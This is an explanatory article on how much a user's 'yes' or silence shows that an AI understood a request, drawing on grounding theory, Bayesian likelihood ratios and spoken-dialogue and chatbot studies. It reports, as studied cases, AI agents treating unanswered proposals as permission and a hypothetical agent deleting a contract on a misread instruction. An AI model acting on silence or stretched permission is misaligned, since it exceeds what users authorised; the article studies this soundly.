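# User confirmation as evidence that an AI understood correctly

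## What is a user's confirmation supposed to show?

User confirmation is any signal from a person that an AI system has interpreted a request correctly. Systems that book, buy, write code or manage files for people often ask for it before they start. Usually the system restates the request in its own words, and the user accepts or corrects the restatement. If the user accepts it, the system goes ahead as though it had understood.

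Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks) to clear the old files out of a project folder. The agent replies that it will delete every file that nobody has changed in the past year, and asks whether that is right. The user says yes. The user meant drafts that a later version had replaced, and all of those have gone unchanged for more than a year. The only other file that old is a signed contract, which the agent also deletes. The user answered honestly, but the agent had still misunderstood what the user meant by "old".

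Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, defines a misunderstanding as a gap between what a speaker meant to convey and what the listener understood. The gap counts once it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. If the contract had been in another folder, the two readings of "old" would have led to the same deletions, and the difference between them would not have counted. Under this definition, a misunderstanding exists whether or not anyone notices it, and the user's yes in this case helped to keep it unnoticed.

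### Forms of confirmation

The most direct form of confirmation is a yes to an explicit question about how the system interpreted the request. Approval of a plan is less direct, because the user sees a list of actions and has to infer the interpretation from them. A click on "approve" may mean only that the steps look sensible.

Implicit confirmation is even less direct. The system mentions its interpretation, moves on, and treats the lack of an objection as agreement. The record is therefore the same whether the user agreed or never read the message.

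A satisfaction rating is the least direct form of confirmation. Users give it afterwards, and it reflects speed, tone and first impressions of the result as well as the quality of the interpretation. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half first answered two questions from an AI assistant about their preferences, and the other half received a recommendation straight away. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement in the written brief. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and rated the assistant higher for understanding what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). Some of the higher rating was deserved, since their recommendations did follow the preferences they had just given. But the group that had answered questions also accepted 52%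 of the faulty recommendations unchanged, against 39% in the other group, so a good rating is a poor guide to whether the assistant got the request right.

The strength of a confirmation as evidence doesn't depend only on how direct it is. A user who reads a detailed plan line by line and then approves it has probably given better evidence than one who says yes to a vague summary.

### Grounding, and two ways of showing that one understands

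Psychologists have a worked-out account of how people settle such matters between themselves. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that a speaker has not managed to ask or tell anyone anything merely by uttering the right sentence. Speaker and listener must also reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and Schaefer called the process of reaching that belief grounding. It has two phases: one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They ranked the evidence roughly from weakest to strongest:

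- continued attention
- starting a relevant next turn, such as answering the question
- an acknowledgement such as "uh huh" or a nod
- a demonstration, for instance a paraphrase
- a display, meaning a word-for-word repetition

People ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argued that a speaker who relied on the absence of complaints would often assume understanding with little justification. When two people are face to face, even continued attention is positive evidence, since the speaker can see the listener's eyes. A chat window usually doesn't show the system whether the user is paying attention.

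In these terms, the user in the file example presents a request, and the agent accepts it with a paraphrase. The paraphrase is also a presentation, which the user accepts with a yes. Clark and Schaefer noticed that such chains would never end if every acceptance needed an equally strong acceptance in return, so they proposed that each acceptance is weaker than the one before. In a recorded exchange they gave about a book's identification number, one person reads out "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says yes, and the second says thanks. A yes to a restatement therefore comes near the weak end of the chain, where people expect to make little effort.

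That economy does little harm in ordinary talk because a mistake tends to surface in the next turn, while it is still easy to fix. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, someone asks who evaluates a property and is told that the surveyor does. The answer shows that the question was misunderstood, so the questioner explains that it was about who decides the asking price. An agent's next turn also shows how it understood the user, but if that turn is a deletion, the correction comes too late. Clark and Schaefer expected people to demand more evidence for more demanding purposes, and callers to directory enquiries do set a high standard for names and numbers. It is less clear whether people raise their standard in the same way with machines. Abbaschian cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people started fewer repairs when they knew that a machine had produced the words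 they heard or read.

The sociologist Harvey Sacks distinguished claiming to understand from demonstrating it. *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction* (Mondada, 2011) gives his invented example, in which a visitor mentions staying in Pacific Palisades. A listener who replies "oh Pacific Palisades" has only claimed to know where that is, while one who replies "oh at the west side of town" has demonstrated it by using the information in a way that requires knowing the place. Even a wrong reply, such as "oh in the center of town", would be useful, because the visitor could hear the mistake and correct it.

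Clark and Schaefer put repetition at the top of their list, whereas Sacks treated it as a mere claim of understanding. The disagreement mostly disappears once hearing is separated from understanding. Repeating something proves that the speaker heard it. That is nearly enough to show understanding of a telephone number, but not of a phrase like "old files", for which Sacks's ranking is the better guide.

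*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) reanalyses a collection of dialogues in which one person describes a route on a map to a partner whose map differs slightly. In one dialogue, the guide's map showed two vast meadows and the partner's showed only one. The guide mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower one. The partner asked "a vast meadow?" and the guide sincerely confirmed, but each had a different meadow in mind. They settled on the same meadow only after the partner showed which one they meant by placing it just below the blacksmiths and carpenters, and the guide went along with that location. Later the guide went back to the lower meadow and the partner was lost again.

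Such cases are rare overall. Li and colleagues found misunderstandings in 1.82% of 13,077 references to landmarks. The rate was 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both maps, and 12.0% where a landmark appeared twice on one map and once on the other. GPT-5 labeled the references, and a human check of 504 found errors in 5.6% of them. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but labeling errors can't explain so large a gap. People who agree on words usually agree on meaning, except when the words fit two things, and a careful listener would ask in those cases.

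An AI's restatement is most useful when it would make a misunderstanding visible to the user. "You want me to clear out the old files, is that right?" would have given the user nothing to correct. "Every file that nobody has changed in the past year" showed how the AI had interpreted "old", and a list of the files would have been better still. The user's yes is only a claim that the restatement is right, and doesn't show whether the user compared it with what they originally meant.

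One objection to applying this theory to AI is that grounding, as Clark and Brennan define it, requires two parties who hold and revise beliefs. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) also reports researchers' arguments that exchanges with language models should not necessarily count as conversations. This objection matters more for claims that a user and a model share a belief than for the narrower question of whether the system's interpretation matches what the user meant, since one can check that against what the system does next.

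### Who judges whose understanding

Much of the research on claimed understanding concerns people judging how well they understood someone else's message, such as patients who say they followed a doctor's explanation or suspects who say they understand their rights. A user who answers an AI's "is that right?" is instead judging how well the AI understood the user's message.

The difference ought to favour the AI user. A patient who has misunderstood the dose can't check it against the correct one, which only the doctor knows. The user knows what they meant, or at least knows it better than anyone else does. In teach-back, clinicians ask patients to explain in their own words what they heard, then judge the explanation against what they know to be correct. A user can judge an AI's restatement in the same way.

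Mondada describes research by Beach and Dixson on health interviews in which the interviewer restates the patient's account, often starting with "from what I'm understanding". Once the patient confirms it, the interviewer changes the subject, so any mistake the patient didn't correct is likely to stay uncorrected.

Findings about patients and suspects apply only partly to AI users. Like them, users may say yes for reasons unrelated to understanding, such as haste, politeness, reluctance to look slow, or deference to someone who seems to know. Unlike a patient, who has no standard to check against, a user can compare the restatement with what they intended, but only after understanding the restatement. The user in the file example read "nobody has changed in the past year" and pictured old drafts, but the agent's rule also covered the contract. Like a patient, that user misjudged how well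 they understood someone else's words. The more technical the restatement, the greater this difficulty. Someone who asks for a working website and receives a plan full of database terms is not in a much better position than someone reading a prescription.

### Permission and evidence

A user's yes can authorise the agent to act, and it can also be evidence that the action is what the user meant. These two functions are easily confused. The user in the example did permit the agent to delete every file untouched for a year. One can argue over how far permission extends to consequences the user did not foresee, but the agent did ask before acting. The same yes was misleading evidence of what the user meant by "old". Its value as evidence depends on how much more often users say yes to a right reading than to a wrong one (the likelihood ratio). Permission does not depend on that ratio, so a user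 who approves everything unread still authorises the agent to act, while giving it hardly any information about what they meant.

An agent may also know exactly what a user wants and still lack permission to do it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches. One user accepts the offer, and another moves on without responding. Both may dislike sales pitches, but only the first has authorised the assistant to decline them.

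Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios of this kind and tested whether agents could tell the two users apart weeks later. An agent scored on a pair of cases only if it acted where the user had accepted the proposal and asked first where the user had ignored it. Across four lightweight models and six memory set-ups, no combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. A low score does not always mean overreach, since an agent that asks every time also fails, but agents did often treat silence as permission. One model with one memory system carried out 26% of the ignored proposals. The share rose to 53% when the researchers supplied the text of the assistant's earlier proposals without recording whether the user had accepted them. Chen and colleagues also tested proposals that users had accepted only for particular situations, and agents sometimes treated this limited permission as general.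 The best combination acted inside the limit and asked outside it in 43% of pairs.

### What the AI can get wrong

How much a yes can reveal also depends on the kind of mistake the agent may have made. The simplest is a wrong detail, such as picking the wrong one of two project folders. A restatement exposes this well if it clearly rules out the other folder, which the name "vast meadow" failed to do for the two people with maps.

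A mistake about the goal is harder to see. The user may want a new colleague to find the current version of each document quickly, while the agent thinks the goal is to save disk space. The user can still find every step in the agent's restatement acceptable. The error emerges only when the agent faces a choice that the restatement did not cover, such as whether to delete a confusing duplicate that takes up almost no space.

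The user also leaves some constraints unstated. The user did not think to forbid deleting signed documents, because nobody in the office would delete one. Abbaschian calls this common-ground overestimation, which means proceeding as though the other party shared knowledge that it does not have. A yes is especially weak evidence in this case because the restatement may contain nothing false. The user would have to notice an omission, and whatever made the constraint too obvious to mention also makes its absence easy to miss. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants had their constraints in writing in front of them, and even the more careful group accepted 39% of the answers that broke one. Constraints that exist only in the user's head are presumably harder to check.

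Finally, the user may not have decided yet. Perhaps the folder holds drafts of an abandoned chapter, and the user has never considered whether to keep them. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews research in which people form and refine their intentions while they work with a language model. Abbaschian treats an unsettled intention as a separate source of misunderstanding, and notes that one usually has to infer it afterwards from heavy revision or contradictory explanations. If the user says yes to a restatement that settles such an open question, the restatement had no earlier intention to match. The yes may be a good decision, and the agent may act on it, but it cannot be evidence that the agent had understood the user beforehand. A user who objects a week later may have thought about the chapter for the first time.

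## How much should a yes raise confidence that the AI understood?

A user's yes is like a positive result on a medical test. A doctor usually can't see the disease and has to judge from the result, and an agent checking whether it understood a request has only the user's answer to go on. Both the test result and the answer can be wrong. The comparison assumes that an interpretation is either right or wrong, so it doesn't cover users who haven't yet decided what they want.

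How much a yes should raise confidence depends on two rates: P(yes | right), the share of the AI's correct interpretations that users confirm, and P(yes | wrong), the share of its incorrect interpretations that they confirm, also called the false-confirmation rate. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines the likelihood ratio of a test result as how often it occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. For a yes, the ratio is P(yes | right) divided by P(yes | wrong). If users say yes equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the answer gives no information about whether the AI understood.

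The ratio is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a reading is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a single multiplication, which *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives for medical tests:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio of the answer

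The likelihood ratio for a no is P(no | right) divided by P(no | wrong). It is normally below 1, so a no lowers the odds that the AI understood.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple. An agent handles 1,000 requests and reads 800 of them correctly. Users confirm 95% of the correct readings. The table compares two possible false-confirmation rates.

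| | Users confirm 60% of wrong readings | Users confirm 5% of wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Yeses to right readings | 760 | 760 |
| Yeses to wrong readings | 120 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 1.6 | 19 |
| Chance the reading is right after a yes | 86% | 99% |
| Likelihood ratio of a no | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Chance the reading is right after a no | 33% | 17% |

With a false-confirmation rate of 60%, a yes barely raises the agent's confidence above its starting point of 80%. A rule of thumb in *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, an article on AI that reads heart traces, treats likelihood ratios above 10 as strong evidence and ratios below 2 as hardly informative. By that rule, one yes in the table is strong evidence and the other is hardly informative, although users in both columns are equally likely to confirm a correct reading.

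Nearly all the possible improvement would come from lowering the false-confirmation rate. Getting users to confirm right readings even more often would not help much, because P(yes | right) can't exceed 100%. With a false-confirmation rate of 60%, the ratio therefore can't exceed 1.67, and the chance that a confirmed reading is right stays below 87%.

A no is still informative in both columns. Even when users confirm 60% of wrong readings, a no divides the odds that the reading is right by eight, because users seldom reject a right one. But a third of the rejected readings in that column were right. The user may have disliked the wording, or changed their mind on seeing it. An agent that hears no therefore has better reason to ask what is wrong than to jump to its second-best guess.

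Confidence after a yes also depends on the starting odds. If the agent is right only half the time on a vague request, yeses with the same two ratios would raise confidence to 61% and 95%. The medical guide *Likelihood ratios* lists as an advantage that the ratios stay the same however common the disease is. That is harder to assume for confirmations, because when a request is hard for the AI to interpret, its restatement may also be hard for the user to check. In the map dialogues, "a vast meadow" misled both people for the same reason. A ratio measured on easy requests would probably be too high for difficult ones.

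Some systems have treated a yes as proof. *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019) describes a robot that takes commands such as fetching a silver can for Alice. The robot keeps a probability for each possible action, object and recipient. When the user confirms one, the robot sets its probability to 1, and the conversation ends once the user has confirmed every part of the command. In effect, this sets the false-confirmation rate at zero, so the robot can't allow for a mistaken yes. That is fairly safe when the only question is which can to fetch.

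Estimating the ratio by intuition is also risky, even for people who interpret test results for a living. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports medical practitioners' estimates of the probability of various diseases before and after a test result, and the ratios those estimates implied. For a positive exercise stress test, which looks for poor blood flow to the heart, the typical implied ratio was 21, while the scientific evidence supported a ratio between 2.0 and 2.7. The practitioners did much better with urine cultures, where the implied ratio and the evidence-based ratio were both 9.0. A developer who has never measured how often users confirm wrong readings could easily make a mistake as large as the one about stress tests.

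### Four steps to an objection

The false-confirmation rate combines several kinds of failure. One way to separate them is to follow a wrong reading through the steps that lead to an objection:

1. The restatement exposes the error, meaning that it contains something that conflicts with what the user meant.
2. The user attends to that part of the restatement.
3. The user detects the conflict.
4. The user reports it.

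The chance that a user objects is the product of the four probabilities if each is conditional on the step before. For instance, the probability of detection covers only users who attended to a part of the restatement that exposed the error. These steps are a way to organise evidence and are not based on an established model of confirmation.

If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time (another invented figure), users object to about 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and let the other 59% pass. If the system counts everything short of an objection as a yes, its false-confirmation rate is also 59%, almost the same as in the table's bad case. So a rate that looks like gross carelessness can come from users who do reasonably well at every step.

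Making one of the four steps perfect would raise the share of errors that draw an objection only from 41% to 51%. To get the false-confirmation rate down to 5%, each step would have to succeed almost 99% of the time. If one step always fails, no errors draw an objection, however well the other steps work. This can happen when the restatement leaves out an unstated constraint.

The steps also interact. A list of files exposes more than a one-sentence rule, but a user is less likely to read all of it if it names 400 files. Nor is it always clear which step failed. In the file example, one could say that the restatement failed to expose the error or that the user failed to detect it.

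Multiplying the four probabilities from separate studies would also be a mistake. Participants told to read a plan carefully may detect most of its errors, but that detection rate doesn't apply to people who glance at the same line during a working day.

### Why asking again adds little

For a series of tests, *Likelihood ratios* extends Bayes' rule by multiplying the starting odds by each ratio in turn. On that rule, an agent could become nearly certain of anything just by asking often enough, even if each yes is weak evidence. Three yeses with a ratio of 1.6 would lift the agent in the example from 80% to 94%, and five would lift it to about 98%.

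The multiplication is valid only if the answers are independent once one knows whether the reading is right or wrong. Answers from the same user about the same reading are rarely independent in this sense. A user who pictured old drafts on first reading "nobody has changed in the past year" will probably picture them again. If the second yes was bound to follow the first, its ratio is 1 and the agent's confidence stays at 86%. Similarly, *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that a medical screening test repeated under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, may not count as an independent observation, and recommends a different kind of test where one is available.

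Even a small chance that the same flaw affects every answer limits what agreement can prove. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models this for police line-ups. In a fair line-up, each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. A small share of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent and 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt stays below 95% however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. Beyond a certain point, further agreement lowers that probability, because each additional identification makes it more likely that the line-up was biased.

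The same calculation works for confirmations. Suppose attentive users confirm 5% of wrong readings, as in the better column of the table, and their mistakes are independent from one question to the next. Suppose also that for one request in ten, the user says yes to every question without reading it. One yes then raises the probability that the agent understood from 80% to about 96%, and a second raises it to about 97%, compared with 99.9% after two yeses if every user were attentive. A third yes lowers the probability very slightly, because attentive users sometimes object even to a right reading, so an unbroken run of yeses makes it more likely that the user isn't reading.

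A second question can still be useful. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people to guess the answers to eight general knowledge questions and then, unexpectedly, to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger when the second round came three weeks later. Errors in numerical guesses can partly cancel out when averaged, which isn't possible with a yes. But a second confirmation, like a second guess, is more informative when it doesn't simply reproduce the thinking behind the first, which is why the delay matters. Few agents can wait three weeks, so in practice they would have to ask a different question to get a more independent answer.

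### What a system learns from objections alone

Developers can often learn about a system's mistakes most easily from users' objections. But if the developer of the agent in the worked example counts every no as an error and everything else as a success, the agent will look more accurate than it is. With a false-confirmation rate of 60%, users say no 120 times in 1,000, so the agent appears to be right 88% of the time when it is actually right 80% of the time.

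Counting nos can also understate the agent's accuracy, because users sometimes reject right readings, as they did in 40 of those 120 cases. With a false-confirmation rate of 5%, users would say no 230 times, and the agent would appear to be right only 77% of the time. The count overstates accuracy when users accept more wrong readings than they reject right ones, which is likely when they seldom object.

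A developer who knew both confirmation rates could correct the count:

true share of right readings = (share of yeses − P(yes | wrong)) ÷ (P(yes | right) − P(yes | wrong))

In the case with a 60% rate, this is (0.88 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60), which gives the true figure of 80%. Objections alone aren't enough to determine the two rates, so someone has to check a sample of readings independently, including some that users confirmed.

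For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and a monitor that relied on such signs would have caught only 12% (the remaining 9% were mixed cases). In one very common pattern, ChatGPT gave a plausible answer that served a different goal from the user's, and neither side pointed this out.

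Many of these users had little chance to object within the conversation, since 63% of conversations contained only one user message. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. They failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. This second finding is weaker evidence about users than it sounds, because no user saw the new answers.

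Hospitals that depend on their own incident reports have a similar problem. In *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) searched the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems for cases of harm that an earlier review had identified, and found only half of them.

Even so, answers to confirmation questions can be useful training data when the errors are easy to see. Bohus and Rudnicky (2007), in *Implicitly-supervised learning in spoken language interfaces*, tested this on recordings from two telephone systems, one for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University and one for Pittsburgh bus times. Their program labelled the caller's previous utterance as understood if the caller said yes to "is that correct?" and as misunderstood if the caller said no. These labels agreed with hand labels 89.9% of the time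 for the room system and 82.5% for the bus system. Some errors arose because the system misheard the yes or no.

Bohus and Rudnicky then trained models on the labels to estimate the likelihood that the system had misunderstood an utterance. For the bus system, this closed 75% of the gap between a trivial baseline and a model trained on hand labels, and adding 100 hand-labelled examples raised that to 80%. For the room system, it closed 48%. Both systems made mistakes that users could easily notice. A caller who says "the airport" and hears "leaving from Liberty and Wood" has an obvious reason to object, but a user often has no such clue when an AI agent has misunderstood their goal.

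The answers also covered only part of each system's work. The bus system confirmed everything it heard, but only 33.1% of utterances had usable answers. The room system used its confidence in each utterance to decide whether to ask, and had answers for 10.8%. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) argues that systems whose own decisions determine what feedback they receive can keep reinforcing their earlier misjudgements unless they allow for this selection. An agent that is confident in a wrong reading doesn't ask about it, so no answer ever lowers its confidence. Bohus and Rudnicky found that the selection of utterances hurt the bus model somewhat but did the room model no detectable harm, even though the room system was the one that used confidence to decide whether to ask.

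### Assent as a noisy choice

The calculations above take the two confirmation rates as given. Research on how machines can learn people's goals from their behaviour offers a model that predicts such rates. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) represent what a person wants as a reward function, which assigns a score to each way a robot could behave. The robot tries to infer this function by treating whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some robot behaviour.

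For example, a person can press a robot's off switch or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing stands for the robot carrying on as planned. If the person presses the switch, the robot infers that stopping probably has the higher score. In this model, doing nothing is also a choice, which makes it a formal version of implicit confirmation.

People in the model don't always choose the best option, but they choose better options more often. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person's choices follow their preferences. Jeon and colleagues do not include "is that right?" in their table of signals, but it fits the same pattern. A yes stands for the agent's plan, and a no stands for whatever the user expects to happen instead. If D is the reward of the plan minus the reward of that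 alternative, then

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × D))

Suppose D is 1 when the agent's reading is right and −1 when it is wrong. If β is 3, users confirm 95% of right readings and 5% of wrong ones, much like the careful users in the worked example. If β is 1, the rates are 73% and 27%, and the likelihood ratio of a yes falls from about 20 to 2.7. If β is 0, users say yes half the time whether the reading is right or wrong, so their answers carry no information about whether the agent understood.

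No value of β produces users who confirm 95% of right readings and 60% of wrong ones, because the formula always puts the chance of a yes below one half when the plan is worse than the alternative. Noise alone therefore cannot explain users who confirm most wrong readings. Saying no may be less attractive than the agent assumes, because a correction takes effort and the next attempt may be no better. In that case, a yes is still some evidence that the plan seemed good enough to accept. Alternatively, something such as acquiescence bias may push users toward yes regardless of the plan, and then a yes is much weaker evidence of what they want.

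An agent that treats this kind of systematic error as random noise can reach the opposite of the right conclusion. Suppose it gives 1,000 users the same wrong reading of a common phrase, and 600 of them confirm it. If the agent assumes that users' errors are random, it will take the majority as overwhelming evidence that the reading is right, and asking more users will make it more certain. If it knew how often users confirm right and wrong readings, it would conclude that the reading is wrong, because about 950 users should have confirmed a right one. The agent's false assumption about the bias does more harm here than the bias itself. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related point that when developers train AI models on human judgements, neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random error in the labels, but standard training doesn't remove an error that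 leans consistently in one direction.

The agent can also be wrong about which responses were available to the user. For example, a user who closed the window before the agent's message appeared had no chance to object, so they did not choose to stay silent. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses what happens when a robot misjudges which feedback a person could have given. Some of these mistakes do little damage, but in the worst case the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants.

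In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a model of the user can be almost exactly right about how people behave and still lead to a very large error in the inferred goal, if people deviate from the model in just the wrong places. But constructing such a case takes an adversary who places the deviations at exactly the actions the learner observes. They also proved that if people's choices respond smoothly to changes in what they want, in a sense the proof makes precise, the expected error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model. Simulations and an experiment with people playing a moon-landing game were consistent with this second result. The theorems concern people demonstrating a task, so they apply to yes-or-no answers only by analogy, but they suggest that even a rough measurement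 of the false-confirmation rate is worth having.

Another response is to trust some answers less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one human judgement to the next. A language model estimates how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the training procedure lowers β for the suspect ones. In a test on simulated judgements, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β. An agent could do something similar by giving little weight to a yes that arrives one second after a long plan. But lowering β only moves the likelihood ratio of that yes towards 1, which makes the agent less sure of a wrong reading without indicating the right one. In the experiment, the information about the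 right answer came from the quarter of judgements that were still correct.

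## What do recorded conversations with machines show about yes and about silence?

The telephone systems of the 1990s and 2000s offered nearly ideal conditions for confirmation. They asked about one fact at a time, such as a station or a starting time, and the caller knew the right answer. Speech recognition was also poor, so there were many possible errors to check.

### A yes about a single fact

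In *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (1999), Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues analysed 120 calls to two Dutch train-timetable systems. Twenty people phoned both systems with travel queries set by the researchers. One system used only explicit confirmation, and the other mostly used implicit confirmation. If a caller seemed to want a train to Swalmen, an explicit confirmation would be "Do you want to go to Swalmen?" An implicit one would be "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?", which mentions the destination while asking for the time.

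The explicit checks worked well. Callers said yes to 92.8% of the 211 correct ones and 6.1% of the 116 incorrect ones, so a yes had a likelihood ratio of about 15. Overall, 65% of the explicit checks were correct, compared with 97% of those that received a yes.

A no was even clearer, since no caller said it to a correct check. But callers said no to only 57% of the incorrect ones. Many gave the right station instead or replied in some other way. The lack of a yes was therefore a better warning than a no. It caught 94% of the errors, and 88% of the checks without a yes contained an error.

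These rates are probably too favourable, because Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 of the 487 exchanges from their analysis. In some of these, the caller was cut off or asked about something else. In others, the caller accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose, which a false-confirmation rate should include. They don't report how many there were of each kind. In the worst case, where all 44 were yeses to incorrect explicit checks, the false-confirmation rate would be 32% and the likelihood ratio about 3. If only 11 were, the ratio would still fall from 15 to between 6 and 7.

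A second measurement comes from RoomLine, Carnegie Mellon's conference-room system. Its developers transcribed 449 sessions and marked whether each value the system tried to confirm matched what the caller had said. When the system asked explicitly, callers said yes to 94% of 1,159 correct values and 1% of 279 incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of 94.

That number is very uncertain because one per cent of 279 is only about three answers. One more mistaken yes would lower the ratio to roughly 70, and one fewer would raise it to roughly 130. If there were three, the usual 95% interval for the false-confirmation rate is about 0.2% to 3%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 30 to more than 400. The same calculation for the timetable systems gives a range of about 8 to 37. Both ranges are too narrow because they treat all the answers as independent, although each caller gave many of them. Even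 so, a yes in RoomLine was clearly strong evidence, and a yes to the Dutch systems probably was too.

The callers had two advantages that users of an AI agent often lack. They were working through set tasks, so most of the system's questions had a definite right answer. Errors were also easy to recognise, because a caller planning a journey would know that two stations with similar names were different places.

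### Silence about the same facts

RoomLine also used implicit confirmation, which allows a comparison between a yes and silence in the same system and about the same kinds of facts. Sometimes it repeated a value while asking for the next one, as in the Swalmen example. At other times it mentioned a value only incidentally. For example, after a caller asked for Friday, the system might say that it had found three rooms on Monday afternoon and ask whether the caller wanted a small or a large one.

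The table shows how often callers did not try to correct a value. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for the absence of a correction, calculated from these counts.

| How RoomLine presented the value | Correct values that callers let pass | Wrong values that callers let pass | Likelihood ratio of no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 1,159 of 1,159 | 29 of 279 (10%) | 9.6 |
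| Implicit confirmation | 552 of 554 | 118 of 229 (52%) | 1.9 |
| Incidental mention | 2,714 of 2,725 | 319 of 457 (70%) | 1.4 |

Callers failed to correct about half of the wrong values that RoomLine confirmed implicitly, and more than two thirds of those it mentioned incidentally. Their silence was very weak evidence that the system had understood them, even though the facts were simple and the system had just said the wrong values aloud.

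The first row shows the value of waiting for an actual yes. Callers left 29 wrong values uncorrected after an explicit question, but they said yes to only about three of them. In most of the other cases, they were trying to change the subject. If the system had counted every reply without a correction as a yes, the likelihood ratio would have fallen from 94 to below 10.

The two rows don't come from a controlled experiment, because RoomLine usually chose how to confirm a value by how confident it was in what it had recognised, and asked explicitly when confidence was low. The wrong values in the second row may therefore have been harder to notice than those in the first. This seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in how often callers let errors pass, particularly as the system chose its action at random a fifth of the time.

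In the Dutch data, Krahmer and colleagues found corrections in 92% of the replies to incorrect implicit checks, compared with about half in RoomLine. But there were only 26 such replies, and the researchers had already removed the cases where callers accepted a wrong result. If 20 of the 44 excluded exchanges were incorrect implicit checks that the caller let pass, the Dutch share of corrections would also be about half.

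Implicit checks are also harder to correct. Someone who hears "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?" but isn't going there has to ignore the question about time and dispute the destination. In the Dutch calls, replies to incorrect implicit checks averaged seven words, compared with three and a half for incorrect explicit ones.

Even "yes" and "no" are less useful when the system mentions a value only in passing. RoomLine's callers said no after 19% of the correct values mentioned this way, presumably because they were answering the question that came next.

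RoomLine's own rules treated silence as stronger evidence than it was. After an implicit confirmation, the system assumed that its value was right unless it recognised a no or a new value, and raised its confidence to 95%. Of the values that callers let pass, 82% were right. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (2005), Bohus and Rudnicky replaced rules of this kind with a model that learned from data how much each type of response should change the system's confidence. The model did significantly better than the rules that most spoken dialogue systems used at the time.

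### Which errors callers let pass

The callers failed to correct 118 wrong values straight away, but not simply because they were inattentive. They corrected 49 later in the call, including 47 that would have spoiled the booking. They never corrected another 14 errors of that kind, which contributed to failed tasks. The remaining 55 didn't affect whether the caller got a suitable room. For instance, if RoomLine wrongly concluded that someone wanted a whiteboard, the caller could ignore the error as long as the room was free at the right time.

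Callers eventually corrected 47 of the 61 serious errors that they had first let pass, but only 2 of the 57 harmless ones. In Abbaschian's terms, most of the harmless ones weren't misunderstandings, because they didn't change the outcome. Silence is therefore somewhat better evidence that the task will succeed than the ratio of 1.9 suggests.

This selective silence works only if the caller knows which errors matter and has time to correct them. RoomLine made the booking at the end of the call, so a wrong date did no harm for several turns. An AI agent that acts immediately leaves no time for correction, and the user may not know which of the agent's assumptions will turn out to matter.

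### Silence in chatbot conversations

Chatbots usually answer without restating the request or asking whether they have understood it, so their logs contain very few confirmations from users. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. A language model classified 82% of the messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Developers who want to know whether a chatbot understood its users therefore have to rely mostly on messages that continue the conversation without judging the answer.

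How silent users seem depends heavily on what counts as feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000. Both papers used automatic classification on the same collection, but their results imply that users gave no feedback in 87% and 52% of conversations, respectively.

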